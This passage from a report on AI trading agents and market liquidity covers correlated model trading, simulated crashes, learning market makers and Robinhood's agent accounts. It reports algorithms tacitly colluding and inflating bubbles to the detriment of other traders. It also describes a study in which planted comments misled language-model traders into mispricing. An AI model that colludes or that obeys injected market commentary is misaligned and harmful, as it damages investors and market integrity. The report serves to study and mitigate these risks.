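In the simulated crashes, hundreds of agents followed one model's rules and sold within minutes of one another. The agents that real people use differ in their models, instructions and holdings, so many of their buy and sell orders could offset each other, and liquidity providers would have to absorb only the difference.

### Why a small correlation matters

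Suppose that each of *N* agents either buys or sells 100 shares, with equal chance. The variance of their total order flow is the sum of *N* individual variances plus one covariance for every ordered pair of agents. If all pairs have the same correlation *r*, the variance is proportional to

*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*.

For 1,000 agents, who trade 100,000 shares in every row:

| Correlation *r* | *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r* | Typical imbalance, in shares | Equivalent number of independent traders |
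|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,990 | 10,500 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 100,900 | 31,800 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

The typical imbalance is the standard deviation of purchases minus sales. At *r* = 0, a market maker can match nearly every buyer with a seller. At *r* = 0.1, any two agents trade in the same direction 55% of the time instead of 50%. That difference would be hard to notice, yet it makes the typical imbalance ten times as large. The last column gives the number of independent traders who would produce the same imbalance if they split the same 100,000 shares among them.

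Adding agents doesn't help a liquidity provider much once their trades are correlated. If the number of agents rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the provider earns the spread on ten times as many trades. The typical imbalance between buy and sell orders grows only about threefold if the agents trade independently, but tenfold if *r* is 0.1. The provider may also mistake one-sided orders for informed trading and widen its spread.

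### How alike language models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market, varying the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per description and removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, because trading towards fair value is useful. The remaining trading was correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies. However many models were averaged, the variance of this remaining part would not fall below about half of a single model's, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.48. This estimate comes from only seven models, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

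Other studies support this. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, warned that models at many firms could all signal "sell" at once. Wang and Saxena cite McClellan's finding that stock predictions moved together across eight language models, and an experiment by Apte in which shared prompts concentrated agents' trades. They also cite a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

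Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The correlation is high partly because models that make the same call are right or wrong together.

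The models differed more in how often their calls were "sell", from 1.8% for Claude to 27.5% for DeepSeek. Most of DeepSeek's "sell" calls must have come on days when at least one other model made no call on the stock. Agents following the unanimous calls would also have bought after prices fell, when buyers are most needed. A shared bias like this could inflate prices but would not by itself cause a rush to sell.

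Using several models doesn't guarantee varied orders either. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran simulated markets with five agents from each of three small model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They changed only the wording of a layoff announcement. When the text explained the news instead of just stating it, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the agents as a whole went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to placing 55 more buy orders than sell orders. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) describes two funds that use different software but buy the same assets after good news and sell them after losses, so to a liquidity provider they are effectively a single customer.

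Shared information can make likeness harmful even among models that otherwise trade well. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, language models pulled the price towards fair value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up only of language models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from fair value as in markets of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet's orders went in the right direction, down from 100% with neutral comments. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures obedience.

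### Two hundred agents in a live market

In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents for seven trading days in October 2026. Each agent managed a $100,000 paper account at live prices, so its orders could not move the market. The agents ran on four models and were split into groups of ten. In one group per model, the agents worked in isolation, while those in the other groups could read their groupmates' posts or notes.

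All 50 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whether or not they could communicate, and 46 of them did so on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second of the market's opening. Having the same model, instructions and morning schedule was enough to make their trades coincide without communication.

Communication mattered more for selling. In the isolated groups, 14–53% of sales came within 30 minutes of a groupmate's sale of the same stock, compared with 40–91% in the communicating groups. All 16 communicating groups had a higher share than the isolated group using the same model. The experiment had only one group for each combination of model and form of communication, so it can't show which form mattered most.

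Selling rules also spread from agent to agent. One agent posted a plan to halve its holding of a semiconductor fund if the fund lagged the market by more than 2% in a day while certain other sectors rose. All ten members of its group adopted the rule before the next trading day opened. The same ten later moved their stop orders on TSMC to between $438 and $442, eight of them to exactly $440. But agents can arrive at the same number separately. Nine of ten Opus agents in another group chose the same warning level for risky corporate bonds, although no agent in that group had posted it.

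### Why ignoring the crowd is not enough

A Federal Reserve staff experiment seems to contradict these findings. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models. In the experiment, an asset has either a high or a low value. Each trader sees the history of earlier trades and a private coloured signal that makes one value more likely. A trader herds by ignoring the signal and following the earlier trades.

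The language models based 61–97% of their decisions on the private signal, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models set the signal aside because of others' trades in 0–9% of their decisions, and the professionals did so in about 20%. When the models did this, they traded against the trend. Even when Hansen and Lee explained how to maximize profit, which sometimes requires following others, the models still tended not to herd.

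This is good evidence that these models don't readily imitate other traders. But the experiment gives traders different signals, so their orders vary when each acts on its own signal. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same headline. If they all ignore the crowd and rely more on the headline, *r* approaches 1 without any imitation. Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly and explicitly leave aside the effects of many firms using the same models.

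In one of their variations, red meant that a high value was likely and green a low one, and the models reacted alike, making very few rational decisions. Agents with the same learned associations could misread the same unusual announcement together.

Language models also follow other people's opinions in some settings. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models that rated stocks after reading analysts' reports copied fake analyst ratings about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 10% to 60% across models. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) concludes that nobody knows which tendency dominates in live markets, and finds no study that applies the standard market-wide measures of herding to live agent trading.

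### A model of automated wealth management

Whether such likeness could drag down a whole market depends on how the agents act on their shared views. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates agents that manage clients' savings in 20 large US stocks, using daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms views on the stocks and adjusts its client's portfolio. Some also follow automatic rules to cut risk. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. Clients consult their agents more often after large price moves.

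#### How many independent investors?

Kohli's correlation between two clients' agents is

*r* = (1 − *h*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*],

where *h* is the part of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances, *ρ* is the correlation between different providers' models, and *H* is the chance that two clients use the same provider. Kohli assumes that *h* is 0.4 and takes *ρ* = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. The result is an *r* of 0.49, so millions of clients amount to about two independent investors. If clients were spread evenly over countless providers, *r* would still be 0.29, equivalent to 3.5 investors. This lower bound depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, *h* and *ρ*.

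#### When sales cause more sales

If the price impact of selling is proportional to its size, an initial fall grows to 1/(1 − *κ*) times its size, with

*κ* = *π* × *ε* × *λ* × *α*/*D*.

Here *α* is the agents' share of the market, *π* the fraction of their wealth under a selling rule, *ε* how much they sell under that rule for a given fall, *λ* the price impact and *D* the market's depth. This is the loss spiral's formula, with *κ* in place of *f*. If *κ* is 0.2, halving the depth doubles *κ* to 0.4 and raises the multiple from 1.25 to 1.67. At a fifth of the original depth, *κ* reaches 1 and the fall has no limit.

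The full simulation stays far from that point. Its price impact grows with the square root of the imbalance, so four times the selling moves the price only twice as far. Kohli estimated *κ* at just 0.06 even when impact was proportional to the imbalance, everyone had selling rules and agents held 20% of the market. The losses came mostly from many agents selling at the same time, and hardly at all from their sales triggering more sales.

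#### Crowded stocks and falling indexes

Kohli measures how far agents push the index down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. A slower system with the same views, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates, caused falls 53–68% as large. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so an authority monitoring it would have missed the problem.

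Replacing today's mix of providers with ten equally popular ones made no detectable difference to these index falls. An agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it, so agents with shared preferences crowd into and out of particular stocks without much net selling across the market. Selling rules, by contrast, make agents reduce all their holdings at once.

The simulations only weakly support Kohli's conclusion that concentration on one model drives crowding in individual stocks. Splitting agents equally among ten model providers reduced stocks' swings relative to the index by 1% when agents had ordinary views and by 5% when they had strong ones. A large effect was unlikely because, by the formula, *r* would fall only from 0.49 to 0.32, making the typical imbalance a fifth smaller and, with square-root impact, the price move about a tenth smaller. Making views more personal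 reduced the swings more, by 10–15%.

Concentration mattered when one provider made a mistake about the whole market. An overly pessimistic signal from the dominant provider lowered the index by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it came from one of ten equal providers. If all providers received the same false signal, the index fell by about 1.2–1.3% however many there were. Concentration thus seems harmless to the index only as long as the models' recommendations are about which stocks to prefer, not whether to leave the market altogether.

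#### Changing how the agents sell

Changes to the automation reduced the worst index falls much more. These are Kohli's results with agents holding 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on the worst index falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | no detectable change |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' share of trading after heavy flows | −35% |
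| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Combining varied settings with slower selling had no measurable cost to clients. Varied settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, which all agents measure in much the same way. Slower selling worked best for rules that respond to losses, because each sale they trigger is large.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 39.7% fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, but made the slower 2008 decline slightly shallower because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom. These replays may exaggerate the effect, since the real returns already include any automatic selling at the time. Like the earlier simulations, Kohli's assumes that liquidity thins under stress. It also moves in daily steps, so it can't show an order book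 emptying within minutes.

### Shared views, timing and sell rules

Suppose 1,000 agents each decide to sell 300 shares of the same company. If they sell at random moments over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, about 770 shares reach the market each minute. If they all sell within the same four minutes, the rate is 75,000 a minute. Liquidity providers have the same total to absorb but far less time to find other buyers, and they may reach their position limits before they find them. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, varying the agents' decision times made crashes much rarer, but only up to a certain number of agents.

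A shared sell rule is more dangerous because price moves trigger it, as with the stop-losses in the same simulations. It also takes effect when the market is already falling and providers have probably begun to withdraw. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026), the first paper in the series cited earlier, supports this distinction. In its simulated market, liquidity came under stress whether traders followed recent price moves or the balance of buy and sell orders, but the stress clearly reinforced itself only when they followed prices.

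Shared sell rules therefore look like the main threat to liquidity across a whole market, while shared timing determines how much providers must absorb at once. Shared views matter more in a single company's stock, where agents reacting quickly to the same headline can exhaust the buyers without any sell rule. This ranking rests mostly on simulations, because nobody has yet measured how real liquidity providers respond to a large group of similar agents.

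## Learning algorithms as market makers and speculators

The AI agents described so far mostly take liquidity, and the simulated firms that supplied it followed fixed rules. A firm can also let a learning algorithm choose its quotes. Whether the algorithm keeps quoting in a falling market then depends on what it has learned from its past trades, and its designers may not know in advance what it will do.

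### How an algorithm learns a quote

Much of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the profit from each price it could quote. It usually quotes the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random, less and less often as training goes on. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it used:

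new estimate = *α* × latest profit + (1 − *α*) × old estimate,

where *α* is the weight on the latest result. The estimates for all other prices stay as they were.

*Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) shows how this can drive a market maker out of the market. In the paper's example, an asset is worth 98 or 102 with equal chance, and 30% of traders know which. A market maker breaks even at an ask price of 100.60. Suppose a rival always asks 101.50 and the algorithm asks 101, so the algorithm makes every sale. It loses 1 on a sale when the asset is worth 102 and gains 3 when it is worth 98. Losses are more common than gains because informed traders buy only when the asset is worth 102, but the algorithm still earns 0.20 per round on average.

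Suppose *α* is 0.1 and the algorithm's estimate for an ask of 101 is correct, at 0.20. One losing sale lowers the estimate to 0.08, and a second in a row lowers it to −0.03. The estimate for an ask of 102 is zero, because the algorithm never sells at that price while its rival is cheaper. Since zero is higher than −0.03, the algorithm moves to 102 and stops selling. If it has also stopped experimenting, it never tries 101 again, and so never corrects an estimate that two unlucky rounds made too low. About a third of rounds bring a loss, so two in a row will soon occur.

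In Guarino and colleagues' simulations, two basic Q-learning market makers eventually asked at least 102 and bid at most 98. The model's uninformed traders accept such prices only because they trade at any price, and with real customers, quoting such a wide spread would amount to withdrawal.

Training in calm markets can also lead to the opposite mistake. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) trained a market maker in a simulated order book where the pattern of buying and selling stayed steady. During long stretches of one-way trading, it performed better than a standard formula but still accumulated inventory and suffered large losses. They trained a second market maker on changing conditions and gave it a running estimate of the direction of trading. It made money on average.

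### Spreads above the competitive level

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning market makers compete in a version of the Glosten–Milgrom model. Each client can buy one share, which is worth 0 or 4 with equal chance. The client values it at its true worth plus a random personal amount, and buys if the lower of the two ask prices is below that valuation. Clients are therefore more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, which exposes the market makers to adverse selection. The algorithms learned from a million clients in each of 1,000 runs.

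The competitive price is 2.68, or at most 2.8 when prices move in steps of 0.1. The algorithms settled at 4.97 on average, which is 2.97 above the share's average value of 2. Under competition, that markup would have been at most about 0.8.

At a price of 5, each market maker earned 0.30 per client on average. Either could have earned 0.59 by asking 4.90 and making every sale, but the algorithms didn't learn to do this. A single client at 4.90 brings a profit of 0, 0.90 or 4.90, so detecting the advantage takes many trials, and the algorithms were rarely experimenting by the time prices had fallen to around 5.

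The algorithms learned to allow for adverse selection. They charged more when clients' purchases carried information about the share's value, and on average they covered their losses to informed clients. Yet their profit per sale was smaller than without adverse selection. Colliard and colleagues attribute this to less noise in the results. With adverse selection, clients seldom buy the share when it is worthless, so the largest profits are rarer and results vary less. The algorithms then learn more easily that undercutting is profitable.

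Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, studied dealers who face inventory risk but no adverse selection. Each dealer learns separately, using a neural network instead of a table of estimates. Cont and Xiong define competition as an outcome where no dealer can gain by changing only its own quotes, and collusion as one where no dealer can gain without another losing. According to the summary of their results in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), the dealers' spreads ended up strictly above the competitive level. Cont and Xiong discuss such outcomes as tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement. Tacit collusion can't be the explanation in Colliard and colleagues' experiment, because their algorithms have no record of past prices and so can't punish a rival for undercutting.

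### Learned quoting under stress

Colliard and colleagues also tested how their market makers responded to bad news. In one test, the gap between the share's two possible values suddenly widened from 4 to 7 for the next 1,000 clients. In another, two clients arrived one after the other before anyone learned the share's value, so a purchase by the first suggested that the share was worth more.

| Situation | Competitive price | Learned price |
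|---|---|---|
| One client at a time | 2.8 | 4.97 |
| First of two clients | 2.8 | 4.80 |
| Second client, after the first has bought | 3.4 | 5.80 |
| Gap between values widens to 7 | about 4.3 | just under 6 |

The figure of 4.3 comes from their formula with the share's average value still at 2. It implies that the old price of about 5 would still have been profitable, although profit per client would have dropped from 0.30 to about 0.09. The algorithms raised their price anyway, within a few hundred clients, because the estimate for the old price had fallen below that for a higher one. When the gap narrowed from 4 to 1 instead, they didn't lower their price, since higher profits only confirmed their choice. Spreads that widen quickly and narrow slowly would delay a market's recovery.

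The algorithm overreacts to a first purchase for a different reason. It learns a separate price for each situation, and it has less experience with "the first client bought" than with "a client has arrived". Colliard and colleagues suggest that liquidity might disappear suddenly after events that algorithms have rarely encountered, and that this could explain some flash crashes. They did not test this, and their market makers must always quote a price.

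In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov let a market-making algorithm learn when to stop quoting. In every test, it quoted both a buying and a selling price more than 95% of the time and withheld both less than 0.1% of the time. But volatility was fixed and each trade was for a single unit, so the algorithm faced little risk by continuing to quote.

*ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (2025), a follow-up, found more withdrawal. A market maker trained in calm conditions tended to stop quoting, or to quote on only one side, when volatility was high. Calm training can therefore produce an algorithm that keeps trading until its inventory is full or one that withdraws, perhaps depending on whether its designer allowed it to withdraw.

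Little comparable evidence exists on language models as market makers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, language models trade with a market maker that always quotes a spread of 0.5%, so it cannot withdraw. The market maker in the crash simulation by Lu and colleagues also follows a fixed rule, so neither study can show what a language model would do if it set the quotes.

#### Leaving because others have left

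In Aldridge's model, market makers leave all at once and are slow to return. They are pursuing profit, and no rule makes them leave. They absorb orders from traders who follow the last price move. In one numerical example, they earn 0.20 on each unit and lose 0.30 × *q*, where *q* is the chance that the next price move continues in the same direction. Market making is profitable as long as *q* is below two thirds.

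Other profit-seeking traders can see the trend too, and they profit more by joining it than by betting against it. Their purchases make trends more persistent, which raises *q*. Market making stops being profitable when these trend riders' capital reaches 0.51, on a scale where the original trend-followers trade 0.30 per period. Once the market makers have left, the average run of falling prices lengthens from 3.0 periods to 3.4, so a market maker that returned alone would lose money until the riders' capital fell below 0.21.

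A higher payment per trade raises both thresholds, so market makers stay longer and return sooner. Aldridge also simulated market makers and riders who adjusted gradually to their profits. The market makers left at about 0.6 and returned at about 0.1, so learning widened the gap between the thresholds.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

Learning algorithms that trade against market makers can also change the market makers' losses. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who have private information about an asset and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. The speculators earned more than they would have by competing, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

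To see what the speculators gain, suppose two of them know that a share priced at $100 is worth $103, and each share either one buys raises the price by one cent. For simplicity, both pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in total | 200 | 150 |
| Final price | $102.00 | $101.50 |
| Speculators' combined profit | $200 | $225 |

If market makers sold all those shares, their loss per share would rise from $1 to $1.50. The price would also stay further from the true value, so they would learn less from the trades. In the simulations, collusion coincided with lower liquidity and less informative prices.

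*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways the algorithms come to collude. When there is little random trading, a large price move reveals that somebody has traded too aggressively, and the others respond by trading aggressively themselves. Each algorithm learns that it earns more in the long run by trading less aggressively. When there is a lot of random trading, a few bad results lead the algorithms to abandon aggressive trading, much as two losing sales led Guarino and colleagues' market maker to abandon a profitable price. At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked and the algorithms did not collude.

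### Speculators that plan ahead

Those speculators only react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes later work with algorithms that also anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's conditions. These algorithms trade in a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited capital.

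After good news, the planning algorithms buy together and push the price above the asset's value. The feedback investors then buy too, and the algorithms sell to them at the inflated price. After bad news, they can do the reverse. In the experiments, the algorithms settled on this strategy when feedback trading was strong, again without communicating.

It is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do. When no large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish a speculator who stops colluding. The algorithms overcame both problems with a more complex version of the price-based punishment described above.

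For market makers, the main danger here is inventory risk. Suppose speculators push the price of a share worth $103 up to $110, and a market maker sells 1,000 shares at $104 during the climb. It gains $1,000 if it can wait for the price to return to $103, but it loses $6,000 and adds to the bubble if a loss limit forces it to buy the shares back at $110. Because it can't easily tell the speculators' purchases from trading on real news, it has good reason to widen its quotes or leave. The order book may then be thin when the price falls in what Goldstein calls a "crash-like reversal."

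### Would this happen in a real market?

A market can change before an algorithm has trained on a million clients. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) argues that high-frequency trading could let dealers reach collusion much faster than online shops could. At the rate seen in European share-index futures, one event at the best quotes every 0.03 seconds, a million events take about eight hours. But those events include cancellations, and an algorithm also has to wait after each trade to see whether it was profitable.

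Faster experimentation would make prices more competitive, but Colliard and colleagues argue that firms have little reason to choose it. They changed one market maker's settings while leaving its rival's alone, and none of the alternatives clearly raised its profit. Undercutting wins more sales for a while, but the rival eventually learns to cut its price too.

*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* reports experiments in which high prices seemed to require market makers to use the same algorithm and start learning at the same time. It describes collusion in financial markets as exceedingly unlikely. Guarino and colleagues add that the result depends on the algorithm's design. They had the market makers also update estimates for prices they had not quoted, using the fact that a trader who buys at 101 would also have bought at 100.90.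 This led to competitive prices. The inference is so obvious that a competent firm would probably build it into its algorithm.

Conventional high-frequency firms could also undercut a learning algorithm. Colliard and colleagues reply that a far-sighted rival would rather keep prices high and take most of the profit than start a price war. This is plausible with one rival but less so with many, and in their experiments prices fell as more algorithms competed. Competition seems a strong reason to doubt that spreads would stay wide permanently, but it offers less protection in a crash, when conventional firms may also be withdrawing.

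Goldstein responds to the criticism that simulated markets are artificial by noting that the algorithms, unlike people in a laboratory, don't know they are in an experiment. This removes one source of error, but what the algorithms learn still depends on the market they are in. Moret and Lillo's results show how much a different pattern of orders can change what the algorithms learn.

### Protecting the provider or harming the market

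A firm or regulator could judge whether a learned withdrawal protected the provider by estimating what the missing quotes would have earned, including gains or losses on the inventory until the provider could sell it. Withdrawing did not protect Guarino and colleagues' market maker, which gave up a price that earned 0.20 per round. This was a learning error that cost it money and left customers with a worse price.

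Aldridge's market makers avoided losses by withdrawing, but their departure made price falls last longer. A withdrawal can therefore protect the provider while harming the market. Researchers can measure this harm in a simulation by rerunning the same market with the provider still quoting. The withdrawal did little damage if the price falls just as far in that run, but it made the fall worse if the price now falls less and recovers sooner.

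The remedy depends on why liquidity providers withdraw. Better training can correct a learning error, for example by letting the algorithm learn from trades at prices it did not quote, or by having it keep posting small test orders so that it detects when market making is profitable again. Retraining won't help when leaving is the right decision for each firm, so the market then has to make staying worthwhile by paying more for liquidity or limiting the trend-following that causes the losses.

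## AI agents with brokerage accounts: exposure to thin markets and limits on it

Most individual investors who use AI agents connect a general-purpose language model to a brokerage account and tell it what they want. They can't retrain the model, as a firm can when its market-making algorithm misbehaves. Robinhood opened share trading to customers' agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). The customer puts money into a separate account and connects an agent, which can trade only with that money.

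Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026). The latest figure for the money in them is over $250 million, from 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's late-October investor call. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform, and at most about $1,700 per account if the number of accounts has kept growing.

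Robinhood's chief executive told investors that trading by agents was accelerating but gave no volume. Agents use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, but that count includes price lookups. Robinhood told The Information in the summer that some customers used the accounts mainly for research, and that others were comparing agents with one another or with their own trading. As a rough upper limit, if every agent sold its entire portfolio and bought a new one daily, agents would account for about 0.1% of the more than $500 billion in US shares traded on a typical day.

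Robinhood's agent accounts also look further from the crash thresholds in Wang and Saxena's simulations when measured by money rather than by number of accounts. The 1,500 agents that crashed a moderately traded share would be only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but with $30,000 each, they held $45 million of one company's stock, equal to 18% of all the money in the real accounts. A crash in the most thinly traded share required $12 million, or about 5% of that money. That much could end up in one small company if many agents happened to pick its stock. The accounts will also get closer to the thresholds if deposits grow or if agents trade options, which Robinhood has already added and which give exposure to more shares than the same money could buy outright.

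Some of Robinhood's newer features could make agents trade alike. Customers can build an agent inside the app and choose a model from several AI companies, but one OpenAI model is free until the end of the year. A planned feature called Loops lets an agent repeat an instruction, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. Customers can also subscribe to services that identify "key levels" in prices. If many agents place stop orders at the same published level, they follow the same sell rule without having communicated.

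Robinhood's agents are only part of the total. Alpaca, a broker for software developers, released a similar connection in 2025. According to Robinhood's launch announcement, people also use workarounds and unofficial connections elsewhere, and nobody seems to count these.

Professional firms are more cautious. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people made. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, had "conditional autonomy" at 22% and had broad autonomy at only 2%. The survey covers finance in general. For trading, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, cites a review by practitioners in *Agents of change* (2026) to argue that firms mostly use autonomous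 AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. On this evidence, agents are far from replacing professional traders, though she adds that this could change quickly.

### Who fills an agent's orders

Robinhood charges no commission on shares. It earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms that pay for them and usually fill them from their own inventory. These firms pay because small investors' trades rarely signal a broader price move. In terms of the Glosten–Milgrom model, they are buying orders from a group with a low share of informed traders.

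The Information points out that agents could raise or lower what trading firms pay brokers for orders. If agents trade on news faster than people do, their orders will be harder to profit from, and firms may pay less for them. If their strategies are easy to predict, firms may pay more. One-sided orders should also lower the payment, because a firm that buys from a thousand agents at once has to hold the inventory. The payments could therefore measure how much agents cost liquidity providers. US brokers already report what they receive each quarter, and a separate line for agents' orders would provide some of the first direct evidence of this cost.

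In calm markets, an agent's small orders seldom reach a thin order book because trading firms usually fill them directly. But on 6 May 2010, those firms sent most small investors' orders to the exchanges, where few buyers remained. An agent's trading costs in calm months are therefore a poor guide to its costs in a crash.

### Taking, supplying and interpreting liquidity

The main risk for an agent that takes liquidity is a lack of depth. It may see a normal spread and last price and still sell far below that price. A limit order caps this loss but may not execute. For most small investors, the risk of not trading seems preferable to the risk of selling at a very low price, as the one-cent sales in the 2010 flash crash suggest.

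Some agents supply liquidity even though nobody describes them as liquidity providers. One of Robinhood's examples is an agent that automatically buys "oversold" stocks and sells them once they recover. Like a market maker, it absorbs other people's selling and risks trading with sellers who are better informed. Among the sudden price falls that Bellia and colleagues studied in Paris, isolated falls averaged roughly 1.35%, and prices then recovered about a quarter of the drop. A buyer at the very bottom gained about 0.34%, while a buyer halfway down lost about as much. If an agent takes a minute to reconsider its waiting orders, faster traders can also trade against those orders when news arrives, before the agent changes or cancels them.

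Agents that treat spreads or volatility as trading signals may be the most likely to create a feedback loop. A wide spread shows that trading is expensive or that providers are worried, but not which way the price will go. In the dollar–mark data, the book stayed thin for over two minutes after a volatile interval, whichever way the price moved. An agent that sells because the spread is wide adds to the pressure that providers are already avoiding, and if its sale widens the spread further, it may take that as confirmation. It is safer to use these measures to decide how much to trade and how long to wait. Even this can backfire if thousands of agents use the same volatility threshold to cut their holdings, as Kohli's simulations show.

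### Sizing an order in a thin book

Suppose an owner's agent has to sell 12,000 shares of a company priced at $100, placing one order a minute. Normally, the order book holds bids for 10,000 shares per dollar of price, so an order to sell 4,000 shares lowers the price by 0.4%. If depth falls to a fifth of that level, the same order lowers the price by 2%. Suppose trading volume also triples, from 40,000 to 120,000 shares a minute. This is a smaller rise than in October 2014, when volume in Treasury notes rose at least sixfold as depth fell to a fifth.

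The table compares three ways to choose the order size. The last column shows the cost relative to selling everything at $100, assuming that the price and the thin order book recover fully between orders.

| Size of each order | Shares, normal book | Shares, thin book | Price move, thin book | Cost of selling 12,000 shares in the thin book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4,000 shares | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2% | $12,000 |
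| 10% of the last minute's volume | 4,000 | 12,000 | 6% | $36,000 |
| Everything waiting within 0.4% of the price | 4,000 | 800 | 0.4% | $2,400 |

All three rules give the same order in a normal market, so testing the agent there would not reveal how they differ. In the thin market, the volume-based rule sells everything at once, the mistake the mutual fund's program made in 2010. Selling under the depth-based rule costs no more than selling in the normal book, but takes 15 minutes instead of three.

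Selling more slowly also makes the proceeds less certain. If the price typically moves by 0.3% a minute, the proceeds of a 15-minute sale will typically end up about $7,600 higher or lower than expected. That is a reasonable risk to take to save $33,600 on average, unless the owner has good reason to think that the share is about to fall.

The saving also depends on the order book refilling. If no new buyers arrive between orders, each of the three rules pushes the price down to $94 and costs $36,000. An agent should check that depth has returned before it sends the next order, and sell less or stop if it hasn't.

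Visible depth can also understate or overstate the liquidity available. In April 2025 providers refilled the E-mini book so quickly that trading costs rose much less than the fall in depth implied, and an agent using the depth rule would have traded more slowly than necessary. An agent could also trade too fast if someone posts large orders and cancels them before they trade. A sensible compromise is to use the smaller of two limits, one based on present depth and one on normal volume, and to adjust it after seeing how far the first small order moves the price.

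None of this will matter to a customer with $1,700 who sells 17 shares. But if the agents of 240 such customers all sell at the same moment, they sell about as many shares as the 4,000-share order. A size limit on each agent would not catch this. The broker is better placed to catch it because it can see all of its customers' orders.

### What limits cost a firm or its customers

A cap on order size is the simplest control. It works best with a minimum price, which stops an agent from selling into an almost empty order book. Both limits delay sales, so in a lasting decline the customer may still own shares that the agent would otherwise have sold earlier at a better price. A broker that caps the combined size of all agents' orders also has to decide whose orders go first.

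Varying the timing costs less. If each agent checks the market at its own randomly chosen minute, customers get the same prices on average, although a customer whose agent checks late on a bad day may get a worse one. It is better to vary when agents make decisions than to hold back finished orders, because brokers have a duty to seek the best available terms for customers. Loops would be an easy place to start, since an instruction to run "every morning" can be carried out at any time between the opening and noon.

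Requiring customers to approve trades has a similar effect, because people take different amounts of time to respond. Robinhood's in-app agents ask for approval of each trade unless the customer turns this setting off. While it is on, the agents are not AI trading agents in the sense used here. Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve everything agents do. Approval also protects least when it is most needed, because customers may be asleep and unable to approve a sale, or frightened enough to approve every sale at once.

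A halt should not depend on the language model, which may be slow or unavailable, or may have made the mistake that the halt is supposed to catch. The short program in Wang and Saxena's simulations worked independently of the model, but it caused some needless halts on calm days. To avoid shutting out buyers, a halt could block only market orders and let agents keep posting limit orders, though this would expose customers with limit orders to informed sellers.

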